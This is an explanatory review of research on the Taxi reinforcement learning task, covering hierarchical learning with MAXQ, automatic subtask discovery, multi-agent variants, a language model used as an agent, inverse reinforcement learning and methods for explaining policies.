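$$Q^*(s,a) = -k(a) + W$$

Here k(a) is the number of points the taxi loses up to and including the pickup if it starts with action a. W, the return from the second trip, is 19 minus the number of moves from the passenger's landmark to the destination. The destination affects only W, which is the same for every action.

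At the start of the ten-action episode, the taxi is just below R and the passenger is at R. If the passenger is bound for B, W is 12, and the action values are 10 for going north, 9 for driving west into the edge of the grid, and 8 for going south or east. If the passenger is bound for Y instead, W is 15 and each of these values rises by 3, so north is still the best action by the same margin.

If an agent has learned these values perfectly, changing the destination from Y to B lowers the value of the state from 13 to 10, but the taxi drives north in both cases. The change affects the agent's estimate of its return but not its choice of action. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the agent uses the destination, and both be right, if one looked at the estimate and the other at the action.

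The opposite can happen after pickup. If the taxi is at row 2, column 0 with a passenger aboard, R is two moves north and Y is two moves south. Changing the destination from R to Y changes the best action from north to south, but the value of the state is 17 in both cases. A researcher who looked only at state values would miss that the destination matters here.

Even before pickup, changing the destination does not always change the value. A passenger waiting at B is seven moves from both R and Y, so the value is the same for either destination. A test of values can therefore fail to detect the destination if the researcher compares only a pair like this one.

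### When states share only the best action

The difference between the two kinds of relevance also affects learning. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, classify ways of merging states by what the merged states have in common. If the merged states share the optimal value of every action, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy. If they share only the best action and its value, Q-learning's value estimates may never converge unless the agent's behaviour during learning stays fixed, but choosing the action with the highest estimate is still optimal. If they share only the best action, Q-learning can converge to a suboptimal policy.

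In states 102 and 103, the taxi is just below R and the passenger is at R, bound for Y and B respectively. The two states usually share only their best action, so the general theory doesn't guarantee that a flat learner will learn the right actions if it ignores the destination before pickup. In ordinary Taxi it still would, because nothing the taxi does before pickup affects where the passenger is going. The learner would replace W with its average over the possible destinations, which again adds the same amount to the value of every action.

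The method can fail when an earlier choice affects the ignored fact. In the two-passenger task of Marthi and colleagues, the taxi chooses between passengers who pay different fares. Once a passenger is aboard, the fare doesn't affect the route to their destination. But if a flat learner ignored the fare from then on, it would assign the same value to the states after picking up the higher-paying passenger and the lower-paying one, and could no longer tell which passenger was the better choice.

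Jong and Stone give a four-state example of the same failure and a way to avoid it. They apply each abstraction only inside an option, which the agent can choose not to use. The option's policy ignores the irrelevant variables, but when the option ends, the policy receives a pseudo-reward equal to the agent's current estimate of the full state's value. If the abstraction is unsafe in some state, the agent learns not to use the option there. On ten-by-ten Taxi grids with random walls, agents with these options converged much faster than agents without them, even though they had more values to estimate.

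The facts needed to estimate how well a policy performs differ from those needed to find a good one. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces separate irrelevance conditions for evaluating one policy with data from another. An evaluator who dropped the destination before pickup could still get the right average return over all passengers, but not the return for a passenger bound for B.

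### Discounting and the fuel tank

Result distribution irrelevance does not hold under discounting. The longer Get takes, the more the delivery is discounted, so Root's completion value depends on where the taxi starts, even though Get always ends in the same place. For a passenger going from R to B, that value is 12 from every square without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is about 6.5 if the taxi starts just below R and 4.6 if it starts at G.

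With discounting, Root needs the taxi's position to complete Get, and Get and Put need it to complete Navigate. Adding the position back to those three rows of the count raises the total from 632 to 1,208 values, still well below the 3,000 in a flat table. Dietterich nevertheless concludes that MAXQ is less effective with discounting.

Discounting also makes the gaps between action values before pickup depend on the destination. With the same discount factor, when the taxi is just below R, moving north is better than moving south by about 2.4 points for a passenger going to B and 2.8 for one going to Y. The order of the actions does not change, but a method that measures how strongly an agent prefers one action to another would detect the destination before pickup, when it has no effect on the best action.

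Dietterich describes a variant with a fuel tank, which complicates the problem further. Every move uses one unit of fuel, and if the taxi runs out before delivering the passenger, it receives a reward of −20 and the episode ends. To let the taxi fill up at a filling station, the programmer adds a subtask called Refuel, which Root can call and which uses Navigate to reach the station.

When the taxi can run out of fuel, the reward for a move depends on the fuel level. A move north loses 1 point if there is fuel to spare, but brings the 20-point penalty if the tank runs dry. Neither leaf irrelevance nor max node irrelevance therefore allows the agent to ignore fuel in Navigate, even though fuel should make no difference to the route. Root should decide whether to refuel, and Navigate should only find the shortest way. If the tank had 14 possible levels, Navigate would need 7,000 completion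 values for its four moves and five targets, instead of 500.

Ignoring the fuel level anyway would give Navigate misleading values. Suppose the taxi runs out on one in ten of its moves north from a certain square. The agent would estimate that the move loses about 3 points instead of 1, and Navigate might learn to avoid the square. Root caused the penalty by choosing not to refuel, but the agent receives it during a move, and MAXQ stores all rewards with the primitive actions. Dietterich calls this the hierarchical credit assignment problem.

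His remedy is for the programmer to divide the reward by hand and assign each part to a subtask i:

$$R(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_i R(i, s' \mid s,a)$$

Each move still subtracts 1 point, and the penalty for running out of fuel is assigned to Root. This lets Navigate ignore the fuel level again and requires only a small change to two of the learning algorithm's update rules.

Root still has to keep track of fuel. Even without discounting, Get is no longer a perfect funnel, because a longer drive to the passenger leaves less fuel in the tank. Root would need more than the 16 completion values it holds for Get, since they would also have to account for the taxi's position and fuel level.

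To divide the reward, the programmer must know which decision each penalty should discourage. That is obvious for an empty tank, and Dietterich reports that it was straightforward in every problem he had studied. He left open how an algorithm could work out the division by itself.

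## What Taxi experiments show about hierarchical learning

MAXQ with state abstraction stores about a fifth as many values for Taxi as flat Q-learning does, but a smaller table does not guarantee faster learning. Dietterich tested learning speed on a harder version, the fickle taxi. Each move slips sideways with probability 0.2, and the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3 once the taxi has carried them one square. Jong and Stone later used a version with the same rules.

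He added the change of destination so that the best policy would no longer fit the hierarchy. The slips don't cause this problem for a hierarchical agent, because Navigate has a move for every square and continues from wherever the taxi lands.

### Four learners on the fickle taxi

Dietterich compared flat Q-learning with three versions of MAXQ: one without state abstraction, one with it, and one with both state abstraction and greedy execution, in which the agent starts again from Root after every step. All four learners used Boltzmann exploration, in which the agent picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values, increasingly so as training goes on. He tuned each learner's settings separately, aiming for it to match or beat his best hand-written policy after as few steps as possible. He averaged the results over 100 runs.

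| Learner | Start of training | Steps to match the best hierarchical policy | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Q-learning | worst of the four | about 80,000 | optimal |
| MAXQ without abstraction | better than flat | more than flat | overtaken by flat during training |
| MAXQ with abstraction | better than flat | about 40,000 | best hierarchical policy |
| MAXQ with abstraction and greedy execution | better than flat | fewer than 40,000 | optimal |

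The MAXQ agents perform better at the start because the programmer has already ruled out many mistakes. An agent running Navigate cannot attempt a pickup, and no MAXQ agent can attempt a drop-off before it has the passenger. This early lead comes from the programmer's knowledge, since the agent has not learned anything yet.

The second row is the most informative because it separates the effect of subtasks from that of state abstraction, which MAXQ combines. An agent with subtasks but no state abstraction must still learn a value for every full state, and it learned more slowly than the flat agent. Dividing the task was therefore not enough to speed up learning. The gain came from state abstraction, which leaves out facts irrelevant to each subtask. Even then, a table about five times smaller only halved the number of steps.

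Dietterich found the same pattern in a ten-by-ten maze with random starts and goals. MAXQ with state abstraction learned about three times as fast as flat Q-learning, but MAXQ without it learned much more slowly than flat Q-learning.

### What a change of destination costs

Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger at R who is bound for B, and drives one square south. The passenger then asks to go to Y instead, which is three moves away. Navigate(B) still runs to completion, so if no move slips, the taxi drives six more squares to B. Control then returns to Put, which calls Navigate(Y), and the taxi drives another seven squares to Y. After the passenger's request, it makes 13 moves instead of three and so scores 10 points lower.

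Under greedy execution, the agent compares every path through the task graph after each step, adds up the values along each path, and takes the first action of the best one. One square south of R, the best path now runs through Put and Navigate(Y), so the taxi keeps driving south and stops at Y. Dietterich proves that a policy executed in this way is never worse than the hierarchical policy it came from:

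$$V^{\pi}(s) \le V^{hg}(0,s) \le V^{hg*}(s)$$

The left-hand term is the value of the hierarchical policy. The middle term is the value of choosing greedily once, at every level, and then going back to the hierarchical policy. The right-hand term is the value of choosing greedily at every step.

The proof assumes that the agent's values are correct, but after ordinary MAXQ training some of them are not. Put normally starts where Get ended, at the passenger's landmark, so the agent rarely tries a drop-off away from the landmarks and its estimates for those squares are poor. An agent that trained hierarchically and then switched to greedy execution would rely on these estimates, and Dietterich warns that the results would be "quite bad". Greedy execution from the start of training does not work either, because the agent learns the values for Root and Put from subtasks that run to their end,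 and greedy execution keeps interrupting them.

He solved this by switching gradually. At first the agent could take 500 steps before control returned to Root. He reduced this limit by 10 after each episode, so that execution was fully greedy after about 50 episodes, while the agent was still exploring. Its performance dropped as it reached states it had not visited before, but it recovered quickly.

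Greedy execution is not guaranteed to find the optimal policy. In the ten-by-ten maze, the final routes from flat Q-learning were on average about one move shorter than the greedy MAXQ agent's.

### Whether success on an easy task is evidence

Flat Q-learning solves Taxi, and on the fickle version it found a better policy than ordinary MAXQ did, so solving Taxi arguably shows little about a hierarchical learner. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that an agent is bound to do well if its programmer gives it subtasks that are exact pieces of the optimal policy, such as the drives to the four landmarks.

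*An extension of a hierarchical reinforcement learning algorithm for multiagent settings* (Lambrou, Vassiliades and Christodoulou, 2011) compares flat and hierarchical learners and shows how little room the small grid leaves for differences between them. It tests them on the ordinary task and on a ten-by-ten grid with eight landmarks, which has 7,200 states by the same count that gives 500 for the ordinary one. One of the flat learners was SARSA, which updates each entry using the action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the best available action. Some agents used Boltzmann exploration, and others used ε-greedy exploration, taking a random action on 10 per cent of steps.

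The researchers averaged the length of each episode over 50 runs (30 on the large grid), then took the median over all training episodes. The table gives some of their results, in steps per episode.

| Learner | Exploration | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | Boltzmann | 11.46 | 94.2 |
| MAXQ | ε-greedy | 11.86 | 64 |
| Q-learning | ε-greedy | 12.1 | 95.17 |
| Q-learning | Boltzmann | 21.88 | 179.98 |
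| MAXQ | Boltzmann | 35.62 | 169.28 |

When the destination can be any of the four landmarks, a perfect policy on the small grid takes 11.44 steps on average. The three best learners are all within a step of that, so the small-grid results cannot show which of them is better.

The usual reply is that researchers use Taxi to measure how much experience an agent needs, or whether it can reuse what it has learned, rather than whether it eventually succeeds. Results on the large grid give this some support. MAXQ's median was about a third lower than the best flat learner's, and Lambrou and colleagues conclude that hierarchy becomes more useful as the task grows.

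But on the small grid, MAXQ took three times as many steps with Boltzmann exploration as with ε-greedy, the worst result of the ten combinations they tried. They used cooling rates from Dietterich's experiment on the large grid, and acknowledge that the settings need more work. A single comparison in which MAXQ wins by a third is weak evidence, because the choice of exploration rule can make a bigger difference.

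### Finding the subtasks automatically

A more serious weakness in these comparisons is that the programmer supplied the subtasks. Since the late 1990s several researchers have tried to get the agent to find the subtasks itself, and many have tested this on Taxi because its correct subtasks are known.

Hengst (2000) presented an algorithm that generates the actions and end conditions at each level by itself, and used it to solve the taxi tasks with different numbers of levels. *Discovering Hierarchy in Reinforcement Learning with HEXQ* (Hengst, 2002) introduced HEXQ, a method in which the agent needs no model of the task in advance. HEXQ ranks the state variables by how often they change and builds one level for each. In Taxi, the taxi's position changes on most steps, the passenger's location changes at pickup and drop-off, and the destination changes only between episodes. Driving therefore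 becomes the lowest level and the destination belongs to the top one, much as in the hierarchy Dietterich wrote by hand.

The ranking is a rule of thumb that works when the agent has to change one variable repeatedly before it can change another. For example, the taxi must drive several squares before it can pick up a passenger.

*Automatic Discovery and Transfer of MAXQ Hierarchies* (Mehta, Ray and colleagues, 2008) replaced the ranking with causal analysis. Its method, HI-MAT, starts from one successful run and a model of which variables each action checks or changes. It links two actions in the run if the same variable matters to both and to no action in between. It then works backwards from the goal.

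In one example run, the taxi goes north, goes east, picks up the passenger, goes west, goes south and drops the passenger off. The drop-off succeeds only if the passenger is aboard and the taxi is at the destination, so HI-MAT makes these two conditions the next sub-goals. The pickup achieves the first condition and is linked to the two moves before it, so these three actions become one subtask. The moves west and south achieve the second condition and become another subtask. HI-MAT then divides the first subtask into driving to the passenger and picking them up.

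Each drive in this run uses only two of the four directions, and a taxi that could go only north and east could not make many trips. HI-MAT therefore adds any action that affects the same variables as the actions already in the subtask, which gives each drive all four moves. Because the model compares the taxi's position with the passenger's destination, HI-MAT makes the destination a parameter, so a subtask learned from one run to a single landmark works for all four landmarks.

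Mehta and colleagues prove that the facts HI-MAT leaves out of a subtask are safe to ignore if the models are correct. In their experiments, HI-MAT's hierarchies were comparable to hand-made ones, and MAXQ agents that used them learned significantly faster than flat Q-learning. But HI-MAT requires a solution to some version of the task, so it saves effort only on later tasks. Mehta and colleagues present it as a way to transfer knowledge from a solved problem to a new one.

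Other methods look for bottlenecks, which are states that connect otherwise separate parts of the state space. Şimşek and Barto are among the best-known researchers to take this approach. In Taxi, the pickup is an obvious bottleneck, because the agent must reach the passenger's landmark and pick them up to get from the states with a waiting passenger to those with a passenger aboard. A bottleneck gives the agent a sub-goal but doesn't by itself determine which facts the agent can ignore on the way there, and ignoring such facts produced the gain on the fickle taxi.

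#### A learned hierarchy against an expert's

*Learning Abstracted Models and Hierarchies of Markov Decision Processes* (2018), an anonymous conference submission, directly tests a hierarchy discovered by HierGen, a successor to HI-MAT that learns its own models of the actions and can combine several runs. The test used the five-by-five grid, with slips and a passenger who had a 0.05 probability of changing destination at each step. Two agents learned in the same way, one with an expert's hierarchy and the other with HierGen's.

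The agent with the expert's hierarchy and the agent with HierGen's reached similar policies, but the HierGen agent explored less while learning and collected more reward. The expert had tied navigation to particular landmarks, while HierGen tied it to coordinates, so the HierGen agent could use one model of driving for trips to the passenger and trips to the destination. However, HierGen had built its hierarchy from the successful runs of Q-learning agents on small, randomly generated Taxi tasks, and the comparison does not count that earlier training.

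The same submission notes that HierGen cannot distinguish causation from correlation, and compares this to a person's belief in a lucky shirt. If the state contained an extra variable that always matched the destination in the source runs, the decision tree HierGen learns to predict the result of a drop-off could use either variable equally well. The resulting subtask might then send the taxi to the location given by the extra variable, even when that was not the destination. Dietterich's hand-written Put subtask rules out this error, but an agent that discovers its own subtasks could make it.

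### Objects and reusable subtasks

Reuse also depends on how the programmer describes the state. In a flat table, what the agent learns about moving north from one square doesn't help it on the next. Diuk, Cohen and Littman proposed the object-oriented MDP in 2008 to avoid this. As *Learning Abstracted Models and Hierarchies of Markov Decision Processes* explains, a state in such an MDP is a collection of objects, each with its own attributes, and the designer can express the effects of actions as simple conditional rules about these objects.

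For Taxi, the objects would be the taxi, the passenger, the landmarks and the walls. One rule covers every move north. If there is no wall in that direction, the taxi's row decreases by one. An agent that learns this rule on the five-by-five grid can also use it on the ten-by-ten grid with 7,200 states, which Lambrou and colleagues adapted from Diuk and his co-authors, though it still has to plan its routes there. This speeds up learning in a different way from hierarchy, because the agent reuses knowledge across squares and maps without dividing the task into parts.

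In *Planning with Abstract Learned Models While Learning Transferable Subtasks*, Winder, Milani and colleagues (2019) combine the two ideas. They argue that MAXQ subtasks are hard to reuse because each subtask's value depends on the subtasks below it. In their method, PALM, every subtask is a complete MDP with its own states, rewards and transition model, and the agent can plan within it without working through the rest of the hierarchy.

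In one example, a Taxi agent must start refuelling. When the programmer adds a Refuel subtask, the agent keeps everything it has learned about driving and has to learn only the new subtask and when Root should call it. If a subtask fails, control goes back to the level above, where the agent makes a new plan.

Some evidence suggests that this independence saves computing time. In the anonymous submission, an agent with self-contained subtasks finished its runs on a five-by-one grid in seconds, while one using a version of MAXQ that plans with learned models needed an hour or more. After every action, the MAXQ agent had to recompute each subtask's model from the models below it, for all the states in which those subtasks could end.

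### Several taxis at once

Adding taxis increases the number of states so quickly that Taxi is no longer easy. Lambrou and colleagues created a version in which several taxis serve several passengers. Each taxi can carry one passenger, and taxis that collide lose 20 points. With n taxis and k passengers, there are 25ⁿ × 5ᵏ × 4ᵏ states, or 250,000 for two taxis and two passengers.

Each taxi learns on its own while the others change their behaviour, so an action that is best early in training may not stay best. The researchers therefore included policy hill climbing (PHC), in which an agent stores a probability for every action and gradually shifts it towards the action with the highest value. A variant called WoLF ("win or learn fast") shifts the probabilities faster when the agent is doing worse than its average policy would. They tested PHC and WoLF with and without MAXQ's hierarchy, in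 ten runs of a million episodes each.

| Method | Flat, median steps | With MAXQ, median steps |
|---|---|---|
| WoLF-PHC | 133.1 | 102 |
| PHC | 153.4 | 103 |
| Q-learning | 705.4 | 901 |

The hierarchy helped both methods designed for several learners and made Q-learning worse. The Q-learning comparison in the last row is not fair, because the MAXQ version acted at random on 35 per cent of its steps and the flat version on 10 per cent. The MAXQ version could not finish a single run with less randomness. Its performance also got worse as training continued, and the researchers did not find out why.

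*Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (Prabhakar, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger advantage. A planner splits the job into pickups and drop-offs and assigns them to the taxis, and neural networks learn to carry out these subtasks. The input to a pickup policy includes the positions of the taxis, the passenger's location, and whether that passenger is aboard, but not the passenger's destination or any information about other passengers. Unlike in Dietterich's task, the positions of other taxis matter during navigation, because a crash ends the episode with a heavy penalty.

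The system learned to deliver two, three and four passengers. Four comparison methods, all based on neural networks without separate subtasks, still had success rates near zero after 3 million steps. When the researchers started the four-passenger task with policies trained on two passengers, the system needed less than half a million steps to reach a success rate that had taken 3 million steps from scratch. This transfer is possible because a pickup policy has the same inputs however many passengers there are.

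One of the comparison agents received its part of the plan as an extra input and also failed. This suggests that an agent needs the division into subtasks, not just information about the plan. But the researchers compressed the plan's text into four numbers, so the agent may have been unable to recover the plan from them.

Flat learners might still solve the task with more training than the 3 million steps that produced near-zero scores. In the earlier experiment, flat PHC agents learned to deliver the passengers, but they had a million episodes of 100 steps or more, over 30 times as much experience. The rules differ, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Prabhakar and colleagues show a large saving in experience, but it requires an expert to write down beforehand which facts matter to each subtask.

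### A language model as the driver

Some learners that don't use a table can still fail the ordinary task. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025), in *PARL*, used the language model GPT-4o as a reinforcement learning agent. Without retraining the model, they gave it a prompt with the rules, the possible actions and a log of earlier states, actions and rewards, and it replied with the next action. Because the model could not reliably decode state numbers, a script translated each one into a sentence that gave the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination.

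They compared three versions of the prompt. One contained the log of 100 training episodes, another the same kind of log with random rewards, and the third only the current episode. They also trained three standard neural-network methods, PPO, DQN and A2C. Episodes ended after 100 steps, and the returns are averages over 100 test episodes. The last column can be calculated from the returns, since each illegal attempt lowers the return by 9 points more than an ordinary step does.

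| Agent | Average return | Illegal pickups and drop-offs per episode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full log | −696.6 | about 66 |
| GPT-4o, log with random rewards | −807.5 | about 79 |
| GPT-4o, current episode only | −568.9 | about 52 |
| PPO, DQN and A2C | −100 | 0 |

No agent delivered a passenger. The three trained networks had learned to avoid penalties by driving around until time ran out. GPT-4o, whose behaviour Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger describe as random, did worse than a random agent would. An agent choosing uniformly among the six actions would attempt a pickup or drop-off on a third of its steps and score about −400. GPT-4o attempted them far more often, although its prompt gave the penalty for doing so illegally.

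On Taxi, the model did best without a log of past episodes in its prompt. On Frozen Lake, another small grid task, the full log raised its average reward from 0 to 0.66, about the same as the trained networks. The researchers suspect that long logs distract the model, and 100 episodes of up to 100 steps would add as many as 10,000 entries to the prompt.

These experiments date from October 2024 and cover one model, so they are weak evidence about what later language models can do. They show that Taxi is easy mainly for agents that keep a separate entry for every state. They provide no evidence for or against hierarchical learning, because none of the agents used it.

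### Inferring a driver's goals from the route

Researchers have also used Taxi to study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior. Cundy and Filan used it to show that this inference can go wrong when the agent plans with subtasks and the observer assumes that it does not.

In a modified version of the task, entering up to five of the squares carries no penalty, as if the driver enjoyed those streets. The observer doesn't know which squares and has to choose among about 6.7 million possible reward functions. The driver has a few habits that are useful but not ideal. For example, the driver may know the way to a workplace just east of B, and reach B by going there first, then turning back west.

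On the standard map, this habit turns the seven-move trip from R to B into nine moves. The habit alone explains the two extra moves, but an observer who assumes that the driver weighs every move may instead conclude that entering the squares on the detour carries no penalty.

Cundy and Filan assume that the driver chooses among single moves and habits with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of the choice and β sets how consistently the driver picks the best one. At β = 0.8, the value used in one of their tests, a choice that is worse by 2 points is about a fifth as likely. The observer sees only the moves, T, and not the choices behind them. The same moves could come from several different sequences of choices, O₁, O₂ and so on, so the observer adds up their probabilities for each possible reward function θ:

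$$P(\theta \mid T) \propto P(\theta) \sum_i P(T \mid O_i)\, P(O_i \mid \theta)$$

With the standard method, which leaves out the habits, the observer became increasingly confident that the true reward function was wrong as the number of observed trips rose to five. With the habits included, the observer remained confident in the true reward function. In a second test, the observer did not know the habits and had to consider every set of up to three habits, each leading to one of 16 squares. After five trips, this observer gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, while the standard method gave it less than 0.03.

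The drivers in these tests were simulated and planned exactly as the better method assumes, which gave it a built-in advantage. Cundy and Filan also tested it on people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Including habits raised the accuracy of predicting a player's target from 62 to 66 per cent. The method is hard to scale up because the number of choice sequences that could explain a route grows exponentially with the number of places the driver might habitually go.

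## How researchers explain policies in Taxi

A researcher who has the trained policy can look up its action in any state, whereas the observer in the inverse reinforcement learning tests saw only the taxi's route and had to guess the driver's reasons. Several groups have built methods that turn the policy's actions into explanations. Taxi is convenient for testing these methods because a person can work out what a good explanation should contain. The route depends on the passenger's landmark before pickup and on the destination afterward.

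The methods below explain a single action, the contribution of each feature, the timing of future events or the policy as a whole. A good method should also reveal when a policy follows the wrong cue, such as an extra feature that always matched the destination during training. None of the four studies tested this, but one can infer a good deal from how each method works.

### Questions about single actions

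*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a program that lets a person select a state and ask why the agent takes its action there, why it doesn't take some other action, or when in general it takes a given action. The answers come from a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the features that ends in an action. One test might be whether the taxi's row is less than 2. The researchers train the tree on every state in the task, each paired with the policy's action. This leaves no unseen states for the tree to get wrong, so they let it overfit on purpose. The tree agrees with the policy in at least 99 per cent of states.

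PolicyExplainer answers a "why" question by listing the conditions on the path that leads to the action. For a "why not" question, it finds the most similar state in which the policy takes the other action and shows the conditions for both. For example, suppose the taxi is just below R and someone asks why it doesn't pick up the passenger waiting at R. The most similar state is the one with the taxi at R, so the two sets of conditions should differ in the taxi's position. For a "when" question, PolicyExplainer shows the three paths that cover the most states.

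In PolicyExplainer's Taxi example, an imaginary user called Gary asks why the taxi drives south in state 31. The answer is based on the positions of the taxi and the passenger, and includes the current sub-goal, which is to pick up the passenger. It correctly leaves out the destination, which doesn't matter before pickup.

The same state also shows a weakness in PolicyExplainer. Under Gymnasium's numbering, which fits the description of the example, state 31 has the taxi at row 0, column 1, and the passenger at Y, so driving west is exactly as good as driving south. If Gary asked "why not west?", PolicyExplainer would still present two contrasting sets of conditions, although the policy has no reason to prefer either move.

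Mishra and colleagues also ran a user study with ten computer science students who had little or no experience of reinforcement learning. Each student looked at explanations for Taxi states in PolicyExplainer and in a text-based system built on earlier work by Hayes and Shah. All ten preferred PolicyExplainer, and they rated its explanations as easier to understand and better for building trust. Several gave up on the text explanations because they were so long. One student noticed that the agent ignores the destination until it has picked up the passenger.

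That student had found the right pattern, but the study didn't measure how many others did. The students indicated when they felt they understood an explanation and then rated it. They did not have to predict the taxi's next move or pick out a faulty policy, so a clear explanation of the wrong thing might have earned the same ratings.

Whether the tree could reveal a wrong cue depends on the states in its training set. Suppose the state includes an extra feature that matched the destination throughout the agent's training. If the tree's training set includes states where the two differ, the tree has to test whichever one the policy follows. If they match in every state, testing either one fits equally well, and the tree may test the destination even though the policy uses the extra feature. A cue that matters in only a few states could also be missing from the three most common paths, or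 affect only the 1 per cent of states that the tree may get wrong.

### Credit for each feature

A decision tree shows which features separate one action from another, but it doesn't measure how much each feature contributes. For that, some researchers use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time. Each receives the amount by which the winnings rise when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. For a policy, the members are the features of the state. If F is the set of all features and v(C) is the payoff when only the features in C are known, then the Shapley value of feature i is

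$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The values of all the features add up to v(F) minus the payoff when nothing is known.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an earlier use of Shapley values in reinforcement learning explained an agent's expected return, not why it preferred one action to another. Their payoff is therefore the gap in value between the best action a* and an alternative a:

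$$\Delta Q(s,a^*,a) = Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a)$$

This should help in Taxi, where the destination affects the value of a state before pickup but not the best action.

#### A worked case

The ten-action episode from earlier starts with the taxi just below R and a passenger at R who is bound for B. This example compares going north with going south from there. To keep the calculation short, we treat the taxi's position as known, so the credit is divided only between the passenger's location and the destination. When a feature is unknown, we average over its possible values.

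If the passenger is at R, north is better than south by 2 points, a gap of 2. If the passenger is at any of the other three landmarks, south is better by 2 points, a gap of −2. When the passenger's location is unknown, the average gap is (2 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = −1. Under Dietterich's rules, the passenger may be at any landmark whatever the destination, so knowing the destination doesn't change this average. For a passenger at R, the four payoffs are therefore −1 with nothing known, −1 with the destination, 2 with the passenger's location, and 2 with both. Learning the passenger's location adds 3 points whether or not the destination is already known, so the location is credited with 3 points and the destination with 0, as one would hope.

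Small changes in the set-up spoil this result:

| Set-up | Passenger's location | Destination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich's starts | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gymnasium's starts | 2.83 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Dietterich's starts, payoff of 0 when nothing is known | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

In Gymnasium, the passenger never starts at the destination, so knowing that the destination is B rules out B as the passenger's location. This changes the average gap from −1 to −0.67. The destination gets credit for this hint even though no good policy needs it. The last row fixes the payoff with nothing known at 0, which Shi and colleagues describe as the usual choice. With this setting, an irrelevant feature appears to count against going north.

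Correlation causes more trouble when there is a false cue. Suppose the taxi is at row 2, column 0, carrying a passenger bound for R, and an extra feature always matches the destination. North is better than south by 2 points, but averaged over all four destinations, the gap is 0. Knowing either the destination or the extra feature raises the gap to 2, and knowing the other as well adds nothing, so each receives a credit of 1.

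This would also happen with their method, because they obtain the payoff for each set of features by training a separate policy that sees only those features. The payoffs measure what an agent could do with each set, regardless of which features the original policy uses. A policy that follows the destination and one that follows the false cue would have identical credits in every state where the two features match.

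#### The published example states

Shi and colleagues apply the method to two Taxi states. In one, the taxi is at G carrying a passenger bound for G, so the best action is to drop them off. In the other, the taxi and a waiting passenger are at R and the destination is G, so the best action is to pick them up. The researchers compare the best action with each of the other five and conclude that the destination matters most for the drop-off and the passenger's location matters most for the pickup.

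That sounds plausible, but readers can check the numbers. If the payoff is 0 when nothing is known, the four credits in each comparison must add up to the gap in value between the two actions, which can't be negative because one of them is the best action. The table compares the sums of the published credits with the true gaps, calculated without discounting from the paper's map and rewards.

| Alternative action | True gap, either state | Sum of credits, drop-off state | Sum of credits, pickup state |
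|---|---|---|---|
| Second best | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third | 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Fourth | 2 | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| Fifth | 2 | −5.9 | −5.7 |
| Worst | 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Rescaling the numbers would not help, since it can't turn a negative gap into a positive one. The worst action is an illegal pickup or drop-off, so it should have by far the largest gap, but its credits add up to almost zero. Either the researchers didn't calculate the credits as they defined them, or something went wrong in training. In both cases, it is poor evidence for the method that their conclusion agrees with common sense.

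The conclusion is also incomplete. Dropping the passenger off is right only because the taxi is at G, yet the taxi's row and column receive negative credit on average. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the alternative actions, which are mostly moves and so change the taxi's position. But dropping the passenger off one square away would incur a penalty of 10.

### When pickup and drop-off will happen

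A value also hides when things happen. In Gymnasium, the ten-action episode has a return of 11, but that number alone doesn't tell anyone that the taxi will pick up its passenger with the second action and deliver them with the tenth. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, recover this information by splitting a value into one term for each future step:

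$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, O_h^{\pi}(s,a)$$

O_h is the expected outcome h steps after the agent takes action a in state s. The outcome can be a reward or an event. For an event such as a pickup, O_h is the probability that it happens at that step.

To estimate these probabilities, the method learns the expected number of times an event will occur within the next one step, two steps, and so on up to 30. The difference between two neighbouring totals gives the probability for a single step. In the ten-action episode, the expected number of drop-offs is 0 within nine steps and 1 within ten, so the drop-off comes at the tenth. The method can learn from an agent that explores, so it can also predict what would follow an action the policy would not choose.

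Ruggeri and colleagues made Taxi less predictable to test this. The taxi has up to 20 units of fuel and uses one for every move. With probability 0.1, traffic holds it in place but the fuel is still lost. It can refuel at a station, and running out of fuel ends the episode with a penalty of 100. The predictions showed how the policy plans around fuel:

- With 10 units of fuel, the policy heads straight for the passenger. Pickup is likely at steps 4–5 and drop-off at steps 9–10.
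- With 9 units in an otherwise identical state, it goes to the station first. It refuels during steps 4–12, and pickup and drop-off become likely only from step 18.

A single unit of fuel therefore changes the whole plan. A person watching a few trips might take a long time to notice this, and would not learn it from the state's value alone.

In another state, they compared the policy's choice, south, with driving east. After going south, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at step 2 and deliver them at step 7, but it had a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. The chance that traffic delays at least one of the trip's six moves is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 0.47, so the prediction is reasonable if the taxi had just enough fuel for six moves. Driving east would lead to a detour for fuel and a lower expected return.

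Because the task is small, the researchers could also calculate the exact probabilities and compare them with the learned ones. The typical error was below 0.03, but the largest errors reached 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it didn't. The paper describes the explanations as reliable, which is fair on average, but someone who asks about a single unusual action could get a badly wrong answer. Learning the predictions also took 5 million steps of experience for each type of event, ten times as many as learning the policy.

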